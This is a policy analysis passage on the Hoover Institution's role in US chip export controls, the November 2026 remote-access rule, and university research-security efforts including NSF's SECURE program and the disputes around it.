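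*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, has the most useful figures for weighing the policy. Rhodium compared a deal-making approach, which would let Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies, with strict enforcement, which would include ending H200 sales. For each approach, it estimated how many times larger America's installed compute would be in 2030 than the total compute available to Chinese firms.

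| US policy | China's chipmaking grows slowly | China's chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement more than triples the gap if China struggles to make its own chips, but widens it much less if China succeeds. Rhodium expects a muddled outcome somewhere between these scenarios. But if they are roughly right, *Silicon Triangle*'s focus on equipment was sensible, because foreign machines help determine how fast China's chipmaking can grow.

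The allies also remain least united on equipment. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Dutch and Japanese controls as narrower than America's, and neither country names China as a target. In July 2026, three years after the Hoover group's report, Chen and Tozzi's *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* still urged Washington to rally its partners.

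Chinese developers, however, have stayed within months of the American leaders in AI with a fraction of the computing power. Smuggled or rented chips may have helped them, along with skill and copying. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) concluded that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and recommended pairing narrow restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. *Silicon Triangle* seems to take a similar view, stating that "it is not enough to simply constrain China".

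### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in a data center abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license if they know the center will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

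The rule took effect on November 19. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

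The bureau also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if certain reports are filed. The bureau also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that was never enforced.

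The new rule only partly follows the Hoover group's advice. Requiring licenses for whole countries fits the editors' view that officials should presume diversion. But the data center provision depends on what a seller knows about how a customer will use the chips, an approach the editors had urged the bureau to abandon for China. Their recommendations did not address rented computing power.

### Whether there is an AI race

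Economy put this question to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research center, in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), an interview recorded that October. Chorzempa, a guest who was not speaking for Hoover, distinguished three races: to build the most capable models, to spread AI through the domestic economy, and to have other countries adopt it. They also discussed why China's lead in using AI may be smaller than many people assume.

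Chip controls most directly affect the first of these races. They may slow China in the second by leaving its companies fewer chips to run their models on. In the third, they could hurt the United States. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and easy to obtain, and a government in Brazil or Malaysia that now needs Washington's permission to import chips has a reason to look for another supplier.

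Economy has doubted the language of winning and losing before. In the December 2024 interview, she mentioned an Australian study in which China led in 37 of 44 critical technologies, judged by its research, and asked whether this framing was wrong. Her guest, Goodrich, who by then advised the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, replied that a country must both invent a technology and spread it. The American government had paid for much of the early research on solar cells and batteries, but China learned to make them cheaply and now dominates production.

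Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can win the race. Rhodium Group traces the current argument over controls to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If this gives the leader a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months could justify almost any sacrifice, and strict controls make sense. Anthropic and many China hawks in Washington make this argument. If the effects arrive gradually, there may never be a winner, and Chorzempa's second and third races matter more. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expected gradual effects and argued that tighter controls would only speed China's progress toward self-reliance.

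### What Hoover influenced, and what came first

*Silicon Triangle* appeared eleven months after the CHIPS and Science Act and nine months after the October 2022 controls, so it caused neither. Members of Hoover's group may have spoken privately to officials while it was meeting, but no public evidence shows that this made a difference. The call for high-level talks with the Dutch and Japanese also came late, because President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had already reached an agreement with both governments in January 2023. Other institutes were also calling for allied coordination, and the Center for a New American Security published its own call a month before Hoover's (CNAS 2023).

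Several later measures are better candidates. In December 2024 the bureau blacklisted many Chinese toolmakers in what CSIS (2025) counts as a major update to the controls. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, then suspended that rule in November during a trade truce with Beijing. In December 2025 the US trade representative announced a tariff on older Chinese chips that starts at zero and rises in June 2027. This resembles the Hoover editors' suggestion of import limits that start low and tighten over time.

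All three measures came after *Silicon Triangle*, and the tariff's design is unusually close to what the report proposed. But the other two may have had other origins, since toolmakers were an obvious next target and the Treasury Department had long used a similar ownership rule for its financial sanctions. No known official document credits the report with any of these measures. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska gave the keynote speech at its Washington launch, which shows that it had an audience in Congress but not that anyone acted on it.

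Pottinger's testimony has had no visible effect either. Eleven months later, Rhodium still treated an end to H200 sales as hypothetical. The Bureau of Industry and Security did tighten controls on remote access, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Those two bodies are therefore the place to start in tracing any outside influence on the rule. Pottinger and Turpin probably had more effect on China policy when they worked at the council.

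Hoover has helped to spread the framing of AI as a competition, but did not originate it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, described AI as a contest with China in its final report of March 2021. The report, published months before the Hoover group first met, also recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Even skeptics of export controls use the same language. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a "chip innovation race" that will determine which country leads in AI.

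*Silicon Triangle* discusses helping open societies "win the technological competition with dictatorships", but AI was a small part of its recommendations. Pottinger has connected AI to that competition more forcefully. In January 2025 he and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage" in the *Wall Street Journal*, urging the incoming administration to strengthen the chip controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it makes Hoover's influence hard to separate from the industry's.

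## Research security: tracing papers, partners and funding

American technology also reaches China through researchers who publish their results and work with Chinese colleagues, usually legally. Hoover warned about this in its 2018 report on Chinese influence, and since 2020 it has published studies that use research papers to find collaborations with institutions that serve China's military and police. The studies document many links but rarely show what damage they did. This work also led to Hoover's role in a $67 million National Science Foundation (NSF) program, which the chairman of a House committee wants to pause.

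### The 2018 report and its dissenter

Twenty-three American and ten foreign scholars, diplomats, journalists and think tank staff began work on *China's Influence & American Interests* in February 2018. In the revised edition, Diamond and Schell (2019) summed up its advice as "constructive vigilance". They advised American institutions to disclose their financial ties to China, help one another resist pressure, and insist on the same access in China that Chinese institutions have in America.

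The report's strongest warnings are in its technology chapter, which describes a state-run system for acquiring foreign know-how in fields such as semiconductors and AI. Chinese websites listed more than 300 US government researchers and 600 corporate employees who had accepted money from the Thousand Talents Plan, which recruits experts from overseas. Many had not told their employers. The chapter recommends that recipients register as foreign agents and that universities assess risk before admitting students to major research programs.

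Some of the chapter's evidence is weak. The authors treat a joint center for ecosystem research at the University of Tennessee as a foothold for acquiring technology because its goals include international research, information exchange and technical training. Almost any joint research center would have those goals. They also call informal transfers "a far more serious threat" than hacking and spying, then describe hacking as perhaps the most damaging channel.

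The Hoover Institution's chapter on higher education, *Universities* (2019), is more relaxed. It found no evidence that Chinese gifts had compromised any university's independence, and it called for any new visa limits to be as narrow as possible. In the foreword, Diamond and Schell recommended vetting graduate students for hidden ties to Chinese intelligence, then welcoming the great majority and encouraging them to stay.

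Susan Shirk, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a former State Department official, was in the group but rejected its overall conclusion. In her *Dissenting Opinion*, she accepted the factual research but argued that mixing legitimate Chinese activities with illegitimate ones exaggerated the threat. She feared "an anti-Chinese version of the Red Scare" and thought that American overreaction could do more harm than China's attempts at influence. Axios' *The growing international influence of China's Communist Party* (2018) praised the report but criticized its original title, *Chinese Influence & American Interests*, for confusing the Communist Party with Chinese people. The revised edition replaced "Chinese" with "China's".

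Diamond and Schell replied that they had distinguished open persuasion from covert or coercive activity and opposed singling out Chinese Americans. A Southeast Asia specialist at APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center, wrote that he respected Shirk's view but was less worried about suspicion falling on all ethnic Chinese. Shirk's complaint does fit the technology chapter, which counts the large staff China employs to read foreign journals and patents as part of its collection system. Some of these readers may ignore copyright, but governments publish patents for people to read.

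### Finding the papers

For *Global Engagement* (2020), Tiffert and Jeffrey Stoff, then a China analyst at the Defense Department, looked for papers that Americans had written with researchers at seven Chinese universities with close ties to the military, often called the Seven Sons of National Defense. They surveyed English- and Chinese-language articles in science and engineering published between January 2013 and March 2019. According to AllSides' *Report Finds 250 US Collaborations With Chinese Military-Tied Researchers* (2020), they found 254 papers involving 115 American universities and government-backed laboratories, on subjects from new energy technologies to aeronautical engineering.

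The names on a paper show who worked together, and the acknowledgments often show who funded the work, but finding out what else the Chinese partner does takes more research. The Hoover Institution reported that some of the Chinese researchers had worked on classified military projects, and that others had obscured their defense work or left it out of their CVs. An American professor who relied on those CVs could easily have missed the defense work, so this background research is probably the study's most useful contribution.

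The 254 papers are examples rather than a total. The House Select Committee on China later found over 700 papers from mid-2023 to mid-2025 that acknowledged Defense Department funding or support and involved partners in China's defense research and industrial base. But CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies technology and security, found that the department's own researchers had never written many papers with the Seven Sons, and had written fewer since 2019. The findings are compatible because the committee also counted papers by outside scientists with department support and covered a wider range of Chinese partners.

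### What co-authorship can prove

A joint paper is good evidence that people worked together. To show harm, an investigator would also need to know that the Chinese side gained something it could not have learned by reading the paper and put it to military use, and that the United States lost more than it gained. The most valuable things colleagues share, such as unpublished data, computer code and practical skill, often leave no trace in a publication. Tiffert and Stoff's case for harm therefore rests mainly on who the partners were. They argued that such collaborations hurt the United States because China is a military rival.

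In a March 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), criticized University of Washington researchers for writing a 2023 paper with a Chinese laboratory that studies powdered metals. He noted that the laboratory works on materials for fighter engines, hypersonic vehicles and armor-piercing weapons. The paper's title, given in a footnote to his letter, describes a ceramic for dental use. The laboratory's other work is a good reason to ask what the Americans shared with it, but a paper on dental ceramics is not evidence that they helped with weapons.

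*Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) uses federally sponsored research with Chinese defense laboratories as a case study of American policy. Any study of this kind has to allow for publication delays, since a paper that appears after a new rule may describe work that ended before it.

### A risk program for universities

Tiffert wrote the other chapter of *Global Engagement* with Kevin Gamache, the chief research security officer of the Texas A&M University System. They recommended that research institutions set up a global engagement risk assessment and management program, or GERAMP. Before a collaboration began, the university would vet the foreign partner and its funders and examine the proposed terms. A special review office would oversee the process with help from people who know the country and the science. The university would then require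 reports and review the collaboration periodically, because a partner's circumstances can change.

The program would use operational security, a method the American military developed during the Vietnam War. An organization first identifies the information it most needs to protect. It then works out who wants that information, how they might get it and how much damage would follow, and chooses protections to match. Tiffert and Gamache also recommended maturity modeling, which grades a program on how well established its procedures are so that managers can see what to improve.

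This makes sense for unpublished data, designs and code. It suits research that scientists intend to publish less well, because they want everyone, including rivals, to read the results. It also requires people who read Chinese and understand China's defense industry, and few universities can afford many of them. As a partial answer to the cost, Tiffert and his co-authors proposed a government-sponsored body that would share information and help universities make decisions about foreign partners.

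### *Eyes Wide Open* and AI surveillance

In *Eyes Wide Open*, Stoff and Tiffert (2021) shifted their focus from military research to surveillance. They studied the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation (CASIA), a leading center for AI and brain science that also develops surveillance technology with China's police. Barboza (2022) interviewed them about it in *Jeff Stoff & Glenn Tiffert*, published in The Wire China, a business magazine.

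Tiffert described joint research that used AI to tag people and vehicles and follow them through crowds across large camera networks. Other projects identified people from a distance by their walk or their irises, even at night or when they were wearing masks. He also pointed to a proposal by police in Henan province to use cameras and AI to flag "people of concern", including journalists and foreign students, in green, yellow or red. The proposal shows what Chinese police want from such technology, but it is not evidence that any joint paper helped them get it.

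Stoff gave the example of Tan Tieniu, a founder of CASIA who trained in Britain. Stoff said Tan had a stake or a leading position in at least four companies that sold surveillance systems, and later became a senior official in Beijing's liaison office in Hong Kong. He added that Tan was still fostering international research while under US Treasury sanctions. Neither Tan nor CASIA had answered Barboza's request for comment when the interview appeared.

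The data included 224 American research institutions. Almost 40 percent of the papers involved American collaboration in medicine and neuroscience funded by the National Institutes of Health. Stoff thought this research was probably sound, but he was worried because more than 80 percent of the papers crediting that funding were connected to one CASIA laboratory, which he said worked mainly on computer vision and surveillance. Methods from brain research could easily pass to colleagues working for the police.

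The report's recommendations include putting CASIA on the Commerce Department's export blacklist and denying federal money to projects with partners that support mass surveillance. Universities would also have to check where biometric and genetic data came from and whether people had consented to its use. The ethical case for these steps requires less proof than the military one, because a university can reasonably refuse to work with an organization that helps the police in Xinjiang even if their joint research contributes nothing to surveillance there.

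Tiffert said they left out the American universities' names because the problem was systemic and naming them would be a distraction. Leaving the names out was considerate, but it made the findings harder for outsiders to check.

The two authors also differed in the interview. Stoff said there was "no safe zone in China", because the party could divert work in any critical technology to military or police use. Tiffert compared universities to investors in emerging markets, who weigh higher and lower risks. If Stoff is right, vetting individual partners accomplishes little in a field like AI, and the logical policy is to stop collaborating in it, though Tiffert said he and Stoff were not calling for that.

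### Hoover's part in SECURE

In July 2024 NSF announced the program in which Hoover now applies these methods, Safeguarding the Entire Community of the US Research Ecosystem, or SECURE. Congress had ordered its creation in the CHIPS and Science Act. NSF committed $67 million over five years to two linked organizations:

- **SECURE Center**, led by the University of Washington with $50 million, shares information about risks, trains researchers and connects universities with federal agencies. Hoover is one of several institutions that provide expertise.
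- **SECURE Analytics**, led by Texas A&M with $17 million, collects data and analyzes risks. Hoover is a partner, along with the nonprofit Parallax Advanced Research.

Tiffert runs Hoover's team of analysts, data engineers and programmers. Rice chairs the SECURE Analytics advisory board, whose members include scientists, national security professionals and a civil rights attorney. The announced figures do not show how much of the money goes to Hoover.

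There is little public evidence of finished tools. In October 2024 the SECURE Center was still asking researchers what it should build, and suggestions included security alerts and training. In April 2025 NSF SECURE Analytics (2025) described the data and tools it "will deliver". Its main product is Argus, a platform for checking potential partners. According to a company announcement carried by the investment platform Webull, Argus was still in development as the project entered its second year.

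Hoover is more likely to have influenced the creation of SECURE than the chip controls. The 2018 report suggested a federal office that universities could consult voluntarily, and *Global Engagement* proposed its government-sponsored body two years before Congress acted. Gamache, who helped write that proposal, now directs SECURE Analytics. But NSF appointed its first chief of research security in March 2020, months before *Global Engagement* came out. Congress also chose a familiar model, an information-sharing organization like those that banks and power companies use to warn one another about cyberattacks. And while Tiffert and his co-authors wanted a body made up of government agencies, universities run SECURE.

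No known official document credits Hoover with the idea. The award mostly shows that the government bought expertise Hoover already had. It could give Hoover future influence, because whoever designs a risk-checking tool helps decide which collaborations look dangerous.

### Openness and ethnic profiling

The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues for keeping more scientific collaboration between the two countries open. Papers with at least one Chinese author now make up almost 30 percent of the world's scientific output, nearly twice the American share, so the United States has much to learn from China. Papers coauthored by American and Chinese researchers fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. Over a decade, joint work on advanced uses of neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, fell by more than half. American scientists who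 stop working with Chinese colleagues may lose early knowledge of their work.

The decline may have more than one cause. It began around the time of the Justice Department's China Initiative, a 2018 campaign against economic espionage, but many papers published that year described work done earlier. China has also been trying to depend less on foreigners, and the pandemic interrupted travel. The institute proposes "smart openness", built on the science agreement that the two governments renewed in December 2024, with reciprocal access and better tracking of data. But the agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies, so it offers little guidance on AI.

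In PolicyEd's *China & the US* (2024), a Hoover video, Tiffert recommended careful vetting instead of broad restrictions, a more moderate position than the tone of his reports might suggest. Moolenaar wants firmer rules. The House Select Committee on China's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (October 2026) calls for a law restricting federally funded collaboration with organizations on government blacklists. It rejects the argument that such rules would damage academic freedom or innovation. With the report, the committee released more than 700 pages of records from NSF investigations, including cases of scientists who hid Chinese jobs and pay. Those records support stricter enforcement of disclosure rules but provide much less evidence about collaborations that scientists openly declare in their papers.

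Others worry more about who comes under suspicion. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Representative Khanna and CAPAC Chair Meng Deliver Letter* (2026) argues that research security needs data, fairness and due process to avoid scaring away the people American science depends on. Hoover's fellows have accepted much of this. In *Understanding Research Security & Integrity Risks Concerning the PRC* (2024), Tiffert and Diamond included non-discrimination among their first principles. Diamond, Pottinger and Turpin warned in a *Letter to the Editor* of the Stanford Review that using the word "espionage" too broadly could lead to flawed prosecutions and "doubly victimize" Chinese scholars.

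Screening institutions instead of individuals helps, but even a neutral rule will affect researchers born in China most, because they are more likely to have colleagues at Chinese universities. If a security tool mixed up people who share a name, as apparently happened in the records behind the DeepSeek study, it could also attach a military affiliation to an innocent person. SECURE could test for such errors and publish how often its tools flag the wrong people and whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group.

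### The call to pause the program

In his March 2026 letter, Moolenaar mainly criticized SECURE. He complained that faculty at the University of Washington and Texas A&M were working with Chinese defense institutions while their universities took public money to protect research. He asked NSF to pause SECURE's funding, review every participating institution and consider turning the SECURE Center into a national research security center. He named Hoover only as a participant and did not cite any of its work as a problem.

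His examples vary in strength. One Washington professor wrote almost 100 papers with the Seven Sons between 2011 and 2025 while also working on federally funded transportation projects, a record long enough to justify questions. A Texas A&M paper with the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, was about hyperspectral imaging, which has military uses. But the footnotes show that a paper on "GPS data" with a Chinese military university was about the routes truck drivers choose, and one with a Chinese army unit was about a heart procedure.

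Moolenaar found these papers much as Tiffert and Stoff found theirs, and one of his footnotes cites a database from Parallax, Hoover's partner in SECURE Analytics. He did not show that anyone working on SECURE had mishandled information, but it is fair to ask, given his evidence, whether the universities follow the standards they are helping to write. They would be difficult to replace, though. Tiffert told Barboza that the CASIA data included "pretty much every major university" American parents would choose for their children.

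Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, and Grace Meng, who chairs the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus, disagreed. In an April 2 letter to NSF, they praised SECURE's use of data and Rice's advisory role, and urged the agency to keep investing in such work (House Select Committee on China Democrats, 2026). They did not address Moolenaar's individual examples. NSF has made no known public reply to his letter, and there is no public sign that it has paused the program.

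Hoover has also faced a dispute about its own funding. In June 2026 the Stanford Review, a student publication, inferred a Hoover donor's identity from a name, a nationality and the size of a gift. Rice called the story a case of mistaken identity, said Tiffert had told the Review this before publication, and asked it to withdraw the article.
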